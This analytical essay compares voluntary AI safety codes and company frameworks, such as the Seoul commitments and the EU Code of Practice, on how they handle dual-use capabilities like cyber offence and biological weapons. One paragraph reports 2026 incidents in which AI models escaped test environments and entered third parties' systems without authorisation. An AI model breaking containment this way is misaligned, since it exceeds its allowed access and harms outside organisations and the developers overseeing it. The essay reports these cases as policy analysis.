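# Voluntary codes of conduct for AI developers and the dual-use capabilities they cover

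## What voluntary codes are and what dual-use means

Voluntary codes of conduct for AI developers are published sets of promises that a company can join or leave without breaking the law. They are also called commitments, accords or principles, among other names, and nine fairly prominent ones have appeared since July 2023. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their day. Developers who join typically promise to test these models for abilities that could cause severe harm, to contain any they find, and to share some information about both with outsiders. A signatory is any company or body that has publicly agreed to a code, even if it has not signed a document.

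Governments first offered these codes as a stopgap. The July 2023 commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, were to remain in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. Canada's industry ministry meant its 2023 code to apply ahead of a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, according to the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2025). That bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the OECD still listed the code as active six months later.

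By September 2026, voluntary codes were less closely tied to legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits without creating any new legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported Trump's view that AI firms should police themselves, although the signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A voluntary code can therefore be a step toward legislation or a substitute for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation but can establish a minimum level of agreement on the measures that the most serious risks require.

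### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software, some of which let an outsider read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. To find a flaw, a model reads the code, guesses which input the program will mishandle, and tries it. These steps are the same for an attacker and for a defender who wants to write a fix, and the defender may even build a working attack to prove that the flaw is serious. The two uses differ only afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw or the attacker exploits it.

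The 2023 White House commitments reflect this. Companies agreed to examine how their systems could help people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, while noting that such capabilities also have defensive uses and might belong in a product. They also promised to support frontier systems that help combat cyber threats. A flat ban on the capability would have conflicted with that promise. It would also be hard to carry out, because finding faults in code is much of what ordinary programmers want from a coding assistant.

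Laboratory troubleshooting raises the same difficulty in biology. Experiments often fail, and the scientist has to work out whether the culture was contaminated, the reagent too old or the temperature wrong. A chatbot that is good at this helps both a vaccine researcher and a person trying to grow a pathogen, often with the same answer to the same question. This help matters because so many plans fail in the laboratory. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* discusses a project in which scientists used AI to design bacterial viruses. They built 285 of the designed genomes, and 16 were viable. This result makes him sceptical about AI-made pandemics, and he may be right. But if getting an organism to work is the hard part, help with that part deserves the most attention.

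The overlap between medicine and weapons arises in practice. Fakti's *The New Danger* describes a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked many attempts to use its systems for potential biological weapons research, including work on avian flu variants that might spread more easily to mammals. Anthropic stressed that the same research can also serve medical prevention.

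On a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* panel in July 2026, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked how to separate dangerous information from harmless information that ought to circulate. Wain-Hobson has little patience with this question and points to a recent US policy that, by his account, simply prohibits turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. His example is good, but it concerns an act rather than information. A government can forbid a laboratory to build a given organism and then inspect the laboratory, but a rule against models explaining why a cell culture died would also deny that explanation to every hospital and university.

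The codes therefore mostly call for developers to measure dangerous abilities and guard them. The main measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A model that repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift.

### Four kinds of code

The codes differ in who wrote them and in what a company loses by walking away.

Pledges brokered by a government are the most common kind. Officials gather a group of companies, negotiate a short text and announce it, often at a summit. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments of 2024, the New Delhi commitments and the 2026 Accord all came about this way. The method is quick, but it tends to produce wording that every company involved could accept, and the government that brokered a pledge may lose office or lose interest.

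Governments agree on the text of some codes first, and organisations endorse it later. The main example is the Hiroshima code, which the G7 group of large economies agreed in 2023. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as voluntary guidance and a living document, open to universities and public bodies as well as companies. It also says that different jurisdictions may implement the code in their own ways. This flexibility makes the code easy to endorse, but it also makes it hard to tell when someone has broken it.

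A company's safety framework is its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Frameworks contain most of the operational detail that summit texts lack, but a company can change its own framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a fourth kind of voluntary code, optional to sign but attached to a binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of these models even if they never sign the code or later leave it. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties.

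Two codes fit this scheme loosely, because they resemble brokered pledges but were led by someone other than a government department. China's 2024 commitments came from an industry alliance within the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland and the confidential talks that followed, with the Ditchley Foundation as go-between.

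One kind of voluntary code can also include a promise to write another kind. At the Seoul summit, companies mainly promised two governments that each company would publish its own safety framework.

### Timeline

- July 2023: the White House announces commitments from several US companies on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content.
- September 2023: Canada's industry ministry issues its code for advanced generative AI systems.
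- 30 October 2023: the G7 countries publish the Hiroshima code.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies agree the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records more organisations joining by 7 February 2025.
- December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies sign commitments that closely mirror the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*
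- July 2025: the European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- 19 February 2026: India's government unveils the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, as the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reported that day.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of six companies sign the White House Accord.
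- 4 December 2026: the Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles, which, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

### From promise to restraint

The Seoul commitments show most clearly how a code should change what a company does. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each signatory promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that point. If no safeguard was enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

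Suppose a signatory is finishing a model that writes software unusually well. The company's framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In this case, the threshold is the ability to break into well-defended systems without expert help. Tests before release show that the model can do this, so the company restricts the ability to vetted security firms, or holds the model back until it can. It publishes what it found and what it did. Customers, journalists, investors and officials read the account and reward or punish the company accordingly. Each of the seven steps (promise, framework, test, threshold, safeguard, disclosure and outside reaction) depends on the ones before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed US federal framework,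 which reads as a list of obligations but is a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

A voluntary promise can fail to cover the danger at all. At New Delhi, companies agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, complained that national security risks and loss of control were widely discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome, according to Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Dumfries drafters did address biological weapons, self-replicating systems and attacks on critical infrastructure, but they left absolute limits on these to a future international agreement, as Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reported. Promises can also be weakly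 worded. When officials and signatories met on 3 December 2026 to set dates for the Accord, the companies agreed only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A promise also does not bind companies that stay away, which is why the near-absence of Chinese companies at Seoul troubled the Carnegie Endowment.

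Frameworks can arrive late or contain little detail. The Seoul signatories accepted the Paris summit of early 2025 as a deadline. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces their promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, but each company was left to decide what counted as sufficient.

Testing provides limited assurance. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a better prompt or set of tools may bring the ability out later. The 2023 White House text describes safety and capability evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. Its promise of thorough testing covered only major public releases of models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded existing products and models that companies kept for internal use.

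In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation; Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, as Infosecurity Magazine recounts. These cases exposed a further gap, because the sequence from test to safeguard to release is based on the assumption that harm comes after release, and here it came during testing. The Accord seems designed to address this, since its controls apply during training as well as deployment.

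The line-drawing problem from biology also applies to thresholds. Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* noted in 2024 that the Seoul signatories had no common, precise definition of their thresholds, though they had pledged to take outside advice. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The Seoul text requires companies to fix their thresholds in advance, so they can't invent a lenient one after seeing the score, but a company can still revise its framework before the next model.

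A well-placed threshold helps only if the safeguard it triggers works. Filters that refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some requests from cyber defenders and vaccine researchers, and complaints from paying customers push a company to loosen them. Determined users also find ways around them. The White House text calls for rewards for people who report weaknesses, on the ground that some survive even robust testing. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, can run it without the filters. Withholding the model avoids most of these problems but is the most expensive option. Under the Seoul terms, the company itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

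A full public account of a model's dual-use capabilities may itself serve as instructions for an attacker. The signatories of the White House commitments therefore promised to publish dangerous-capability results only as far as was responsible. That exception is reasonable, but companies could also use it to withhold bad news. One way to address this is to show the full version to a trusted outsider. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in what SecureBio called the first review of its kind. By then, companies had been making disclosure promises for more than two years.

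The only penalty for breaking most of these codes is outside reaction. This requires readers who can compare companies and have some means of acting on what they learn. External audits, in which an outside body checks whether a company keeps its commitments, could provide the comparison, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Governments may also lack the will to act. According to Infobae, the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed after the Dumfries launch that companies warn of existential risks from their own products, and governments respond with tax breaks and data centres.

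If each of the seven steps worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole sequence would succeed about 48% of the time. The numbers are only an illustration, and the steps probably aren't independent, because the company carries out six of them itself. All six are likely to go reasonably well if the company takes the code seriously, and badly if it loses interest. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how early an outsider can examine the company's work.

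### Kinds of evidence

The texts of the codes show what companies promised and which capabilities the drafters had in mind. Signatory lists show which companies joined and which didn't, but not whether joining changed what they did. OpenAI, for example, already had its Preparedness Framework when it signed at Seoul. Statutes, contracts and enforcement actions show when a promise has consequences that the company didn't agree to when it made the promise.

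Researchers also score companies' published frameworks and reports against the codes, but this measures only what companies write, and a company that writes well can score better than it should. How companies acted when a commitment became expensive is stronger evidence, but there are few such cases and most have more than one explanation. Unlike AI, older industries such as chemicals have years of outcomes for members and non-members of a code, but the comparison with AI may not hold. Researchers also use theory to work out who would join, comply or free-ride (benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves) under stated assumptions. Trials of audits and information sharing show whether outside checks can work in practice, but so far they have been small and limited to companies that agreed to take part.

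## The capabilities each code names

The White House commitments of 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima code list dangerous capabilities for companies to investigate. The Seoul commitments leave companies to decide which capabilities to look for and set out a procedure for handling whatever they find. The EU's Code of Practice combines the two approaches.

Six capabilities appear in the codes often enough to compare. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Cyber capability here means offensive ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A self-replicating model can copy itself onto other machines. Automated AI research means a model does the work of building better models. Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop a system. Manipulation means using AI to deceive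 or pressure people on a large scale.

In the table, "named" means the text explicitly mentions the capability, and "implied" means only a broader or related clause would cover it. "Unclear" means press accounts of the code do not settle the point.

| Code | CBRN | Cyber | Self-replication | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Named, except nuclear | Named | Named | Absent | Implied | Implied |
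| Canada, 2023 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| G7, 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Seoul, 2024 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| China, 2024 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| EU Code, 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
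| White House Accord, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dumfries, 2026 | Biological only | Implied | Named | Unclear | Named | Implied |

Some of these marks are open to dispute. Canada's all rest on one general promise to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use. China's rest on AI Frontiers' description of the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring Seoul's, where the only relevant phrase is "severe risks". The EU Code names CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and lists self-replication and automated research among the capabilities to consider. The New Delhi row is easy to mark because its promises concern usage data and multilingual testing. The reported terms of the 2026 Accord cover controls, audits and board review, but do not specify which dangers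 the controls must address.

### The lists of 2023

Companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. These were biological, chemical and radiological risks; help with finding and exploiting software flaws; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The list omits nuclear weapons, which is odd because it includes radiological risks.

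A second group of companies joined that September on slightly different terms, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The list is the same, but a company has to attend to an item only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The July commitments covered only models more capable than any in the industry, so a developer whose new model equalled a rival's didn't have to red-team it, however dangerous both models were. The September commitments covered any model more capable than the company's own previous best, so even a company well behind the leaders took on duties each time it improved on that model. This is the better rule, because a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on whether another company built an equally capable one first. But the relevance clause lets a company decide for itself that, say, biology has nothing to do with its product.

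The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed in October and clearly draws on the White House text. It keeps the cyber item almost word for word, with "offensive" put in front. It adds nuclear risks, weapons help for non-state actors, interference with critical infrastructure, models "training other models", disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Its list of seven risks is the longest of the early lists.

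The longer list came with a weaker commitment, to "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A company could hold one meeting about each of the seven risks, decide that nothing further was appropriate, and reasonably claim to have kept its commitment. Under a firmer sentence earlier in the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. But the code has no test for when a risk becomes substantial, and it doesn't link this sentence to the results of the testing it describes later.

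The G7 code also keeps the White House caveat about the defensive uses of cyber capabilities, so under either list a tester has to estimate both how far the model would help an attacker and how much a defender would lose without it. Neither text has a rule for weighing one against the other. In practice, the balance probably depends on how quickly software owners can repair flaws. Defenders gain if they get the model first and can repair a flaw within days, but when repairs take months, as they often do in hospitals and factories, an attacker with the same model has plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

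Only the cyber item has such a caveat, although a vaccine researcher could make the same case as a security engineer for adding one to the weapons item in each text. Perhaps the drafters thought that biology favors attackers more, since no one can patch a pathogen the way a company patches software. If so, they left the reasoning out, and neither list has guidance for a company that wants to serve medical researchers.

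### Seoul's thresholds

The commitments the UK government published at Seoul name no dangerous capabilities. Each company sets its own thresholds and has to explain how it chose them, with specific examples of situations that would cross them.

The mechanism is easier to follow with some notation. Call the risk that remains after a company has done what it can R. It depends on what the model can do (c), on the safeguards around it (s), and on where and to whom the company offers it (d). The company sets a limit T, and it may continue to develop and deploy the model only while

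R(c, s, d) ≤ T.

A more capable model raises R, and better safeguards or a narrower release can lower it. If no combination of these brings R below T, the company has promised to stop. Seoul therefore does not limit capability itself. A model that could break into power stations would comply if the company could show that only the stations' own engineers could use it for that.

Estimating R is hard because it requires guessing how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how much damage each would do. Companies can avoid this estimate under the Seoul text, which lets them define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment contexts, as long as it is "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Most companies chose capabilities. Testing whether a model can write a working attack is much simpler than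 estimating the expected harm from releasing it.

Two further clauses limit a company's freedom to pick a convenient threshold. Companies should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and thresholds should align with international agreements that those governments have joined. For biological and chemical weapons, these are in effect the treaties that ban them. The treaties forbid states to make the weapons but don't specify how much laboratory help a chatbot may give, so a company still has to set that limit itself. There is no equivalent treaty against cyber weapons.

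A company may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It can withhold details from the public when disclosing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but it should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

### What companies put in the gap

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The following counts are based on its summaries of the dangers each framework covers.

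| Capability | Frameworks out of 12 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Offensive cyber | 11 | All except Naver, counting Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Self-replication | 1 | Magic |

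METR's summaries are short and may omit dangers that a framework mentions only briefly, so the lower counts are less certain than the higher ones. For instance, Microsoft's advanced autonomy category could well include self-replication. Chemical weapons appear less often than biological ones, and only six of the frameworks cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cohere's framework is the most unusual because it concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These harms are probably more likely to affect a company's customers than a pandemic is. The Seoul text asked for frameworks "focused on severe risks", and Cohere evidently read that phrase differently from most of the other companies. Nvidia's framework also covers risks specific to one field of use, including discrimination at scale.

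Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. This doesn't by itself break the Seoul promise, which allows other kinds of threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, so the other six companies had put at most half of it in writing. Amazon and xAI, for example, describe when they would hold back a release but not when they would stop development.

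All twelve companies reserve the right to revise their frameworks, so a comparison like this describes them only at the time it was made. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the second version of OpenAI's and the third version of Google DeepMind's.

### Novices, experts and baselines

Eleven frameworks cover biological weapons, but they don't all address the same event. In METR's excerpts, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives novices (people with basic relevant training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI compares this assistance with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

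A model reaches Microsoft's "High" level when it gives real help to an expert, meaning someone with a doctorate-level education in a relevant field, in making and delivering a novel weapon. A second route to the same level involves people with moderate skill and a known threat. Microsoft names no baseline year, but its lowest level covers models that repeat information "already publicly available", which suggests a comparison with whatever the public can find at the time of the test.

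The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 2% chance of producing a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, a 9% chance with everything publicly available today, and a 10% chance with a new model. The model adds eight percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only one over today's, which few people would call meaningful.

There is a good argument for the moving baseline, since holding a model back achieves little if everyone can already get nearly the same help elsewhere. But if several companies reason this way in turn, each adding a percentage point and correctly reporting that its contribution is small, the beginner's chances can rise from 2% to 20% without any company crossing a threshold. Meta's framework is particularly exposed to this because its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and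 other models usually catch up soon. OpenAI's fixed baseline year prevents the drift, but sooner or later every competent general model will cross the threshold, and companies will end up guarding answers that people can find in other ways. That drawback seems acceptable when the threshold triggers safeguards and harder to accept when it triggers a halt, so a framework could sensibly use a fixed baseline for safeguards and a moving one for halts.

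It also matters whether a code covers help to novices or to experts, because there are far more novices, but an expert can do worse things with a little help. OpenAI reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats, and rated this a medium risk under the scheme it then used. Microsoft's scale would give the same ability the same label. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, however, "High" covers help to novices with known threats, and "Critical" covers help to experts with novel threats or a system that carries out the whole engineering process without human help. A model that only helps experts with known threats meets neither threshold.

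Anthropic's two thresholds are further apart still. The lower one concerns individuals or groups with something like an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one concerns weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states.

All of these definitions depend on words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially", which companies run experiments to make more concrete. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it measured how much the model helped novices in uplift trials, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks. Someone still has to decide how large a difference between the groups in a trial is meaningful. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores, which are easier for an outsider to check but less like anything a terrorist would do. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that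 the science is too young for fixed numbers.

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. For each risk, at least one tier must be one the model hasn't yet reached, so a company whose model has passed all its old thresholds has to write a new one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest code is also the least like an engineering document. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the ten principles as a statement of human values and limits against which people can judge their choices about AI. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, they call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", for humans to stay in control of it, and for developers to address "potential existential risks".

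The drafters left the red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems to be set by international agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), which draws on British press reports, people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should also be held accountable under the principles. Negotiations may still settle the red lines. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to produce a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027.

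*King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) contains a principle that goes beyond the older codes: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." A company that tests its model and finds that it can break into hospital networks has made that harm foreseeable, so the wording favours companies that don't test and can claim surprise. The principle has no legal weight, and for now it is mostly useful to critics, who can quote it. If it were made binding, it would need a companion duty to test.

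Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. Freedom Bunker cited the BBC for the claim that the companies had agreed to the principles, and added that none had formally signed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the text has no list of signatories. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) described the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the Buckingham Palace reception.

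"Supporters" is the safer word for the companies, because the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, describes them as participants in the development of the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said that his company welcomed the principles, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them an important contribution to the debate. Neither statement commits either company to specific action. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the September meeting that began the process that responsibility for safe deployment lies with each company. He did not attend the launch.

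### One model under nine codes

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model more powerful than any on the market. When its engineers give the model the source code of widely used server software, it finds a flaw nobody knew about and writes a program to exploit it.

Before a major public release, the White House commitments would require the company to have its own staff and outsiders test this ability, to publish as much of the results as it responsibly could, and to protect the unreleased weights. The preamble includes a duty to make products safe, but no clause makes release depend on the test results.

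Under the G7 code, the company would be expected to do more. It should test the model at several points in development and "in secure environments", a phrase missing from both the White House and the Seoul texts. That phrase looks more important now than it did in 2023, given the cases in which models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The company should watch for misuse after release, and it should share information about dangerous capabilities with public authorities and other developers. It would still decide for itself whether to keep the ability in the product, with the defensive uses in mind.

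Under the Seoul commitments, the response to a model depends on the company's own framework. OpenAI's, as excerpted by METR, requires safeguards before deployment if the model significantly increases an existing risk, and during development as well if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. G42's calls for strict measures once a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", a condition that an ordinary coding assistant arguably meets. Cohere would probably treat it as a malware issue, and Naver would have to fit it under general misuse. One model could therefore lead to four different responses, all compatible with the Seoul text. The same is presumably true of China's commitments, if they follow Seoul as closely as AI Frontiers says.

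A company that signs the EU Code's safety chapter must include cyber offence in its assessment. It must also state which of its measurable tiers the model has reached and apply the safeguards for that tier. Canada's code requires signatories to assess malicious use and take measures in proportion to the risk, but it sets no cyber threshold.

The three codes of 2026 would do less before the release. Under the White House Accord, the company would apply its internal controls and an outside auditor would review them, but the reported terms leave open whether a newly found hacking ability would require any action. The New Delhi commitments would apply only after customers had used the model, when aggregated usage data might show how many of them were doing security work. The Dumfries principles would assign the company a share of responsibility if someone used the model to attack a hospital.

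None of the White House, G7 and Seoul texts obliges the company to take the further step of telling the makers of the server software about the flaw. The texts say a lot about reporting weaknesses in AI systems, and they call on companies to reward outsiders who find them. But in this example the public is at risk from a flaw in someone else's product, and privately warning its maker makes the discovery useful for defense. Security researchers have long given such warnings by custom. A model that finds flaws by the hundred would strain that custom, and a code could usefully specify who must be told and how soon.

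### Vague lists and ageing lists

The frameworks written after Seoul only partly support the idea that a vague code is a weak one. A company can hardly break a promise about cyber attacks if the code never mentions them, yet the Seoul text names neither cyber attacks nor biological weapons, and eleven out of twelve companies covered each of them anyway. They may have carried these items over from the 2023 lists, in which case the older codes influenced the frameworks. But self-replication was on both of those lists too, and only Magic's framework names it, so listing a capability evidently did not guarantee that companies would cover it.

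The Seoul text's vagueness did more harm where there was less agreement about which capabilities to cover. Half the frameworks include automated AI research, and two include manipulation. A company that thinks the risk of manipulation by AI is overblown can leave it out, and the Seoul text provides no basis for objecting.

Defenders of open wording reply that fixed lists age quickly, and the White House list is a fair example. It has no item on automated AI research, which by December 2025 METR counted among the three dangers that safety frameworks most often cover. The July 2023 text also illustrates its scope with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2, which dated it within a year or so. But its items on biology and software flaws are still relevant. The list aged because it left something out, and drafters can guard against that with little effort by naming the known dangers and requiring companies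 to look for others, as the EU Code does.

Thresholds go out of date faster than lists of dangerous capabilities. A benchmark score that looked alarming one year can be routine the next, and a company that tied its safeguards to that score will either apply them to every model or quietly drop the test. This is a reason to leave thresholds out of an international text and let companies or a technical body revise them, but it is not much of a reason to leave out the names of the dangers.

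What a code requires after a company finds a dangerous capability seems to matter more than whether the code names that capability. The G7 code has the longest of the early lists but calls only for attention "as appropriate". The Seoul commitments have no list, but their signatories promised to stop developing or deploying a model in the worst case. A code that applied this promise to even two named dangers, biological weapons and cyber attacks, would be stronger than either. No summit has produced one, probably because every company present would have to accept the same threshold for stopping.

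### What the texts leave out

Most of the codes define the models they cover in ways that exclude specialised biological tools. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, to propose new ones. Scientists used AI in this way to design the bacterial viruses that Wain-Hobson discusses. The Seoul commitments apply to "highly capable general-purpose AI models", and the White House promises about particular models apply to generative models that are more powerful "overall" than a given standard. A tool that can only design biological sequences isn't general-purpose, and on most tests it is less powerful overall than an old chatbot, but it may be better than any chatbot at that task, which is the one that matters here. The same definitions would exclude a program built only to find software flaws.

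Among the biological thresholds in METR's comparison, G42's is unusual in mentioning these tools. The company concedes that there is less research on how to test and contain them and says it should develop measures over time. That commitment is thin, but the problem is hard. Many such tools come from university groups that belong to no code. The tools take in and produce sequences, so there is no conversation to filter, and telling a harmful sequence from a useful one may take an expert. A code for them would need different signatories and safeguards.

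The codes also barely cover weights that a company publishes deliberately. The White House commitments protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the Seoul text likewise covers controls for unreleased ones, so a company that lets anyone download its weights breaks neither clause. Seoul's threshold promise still applies to the decision to publish. In the notation above, publication removes much of s, because users can remove filters and refusal training. A company that publishes weights should therefore judge the risk as if those safeguards didn't exist, but no clause requires this.

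Military use is the largest omission, and the White House, G7 and Seoul texts don't mention it. They treat national security as something a model might endanger if terrorists, criminals or hostile states used it. Anthropic's upper CBRN threshold concerns state weapons programmes, so a framework can treat a government as a possible attacker. But the signatories' own governments appear only as advisers and partners. At Seoul, companies agreed to seek those governments' input on thresholds where appropriate, although an intelligence service that wants to use a model to find flaws in foreign networks has an interest in where the cyber threshold is set.

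The Dumfries principles come closest to addressing dual-use capabilities. Freedom Bunker reports that they require humans to make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and not merely to approve a machine's choice as a formality. This limits who may order an attack, but a model could still find a security flaw and write the attack, provided that a person had decided to use it.

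## Which developers the codes reach

A voluntary code covers a model only if the developer has signed the code and the model meets the code's definition. The definitions matter at least as much as the signatory lists, which get most of the attention because they are short and easy to compare. Some definitions exclude models that would have seemed alarming a year earlier.

### Who has joined

The table sorts members by where they are headquartered. It includes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because companies that signed the 2023 White House text committed to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and four of the first signatories founded this one within days.

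| Code or body | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | None | Stability AI (later) | Cohere (later) |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023–24 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon, Meta | None | None | None |
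| Seoul, 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI; later Magic, Nvidia | Zhipu; later MiniMax, 01.AI | Mistral | Cohere, G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China, 2024 | None | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI and nine others | None | None |
| EU Code, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer; xAI for one chapter | None | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and other, mostly small, firms | Cohere, Bria AI |
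| New Delhi, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None reported | None reported | BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam, Soket AI |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | None | None |

The New Delhi row lists only the companies named in The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, which adds that there were others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies that appear in every row except China's.

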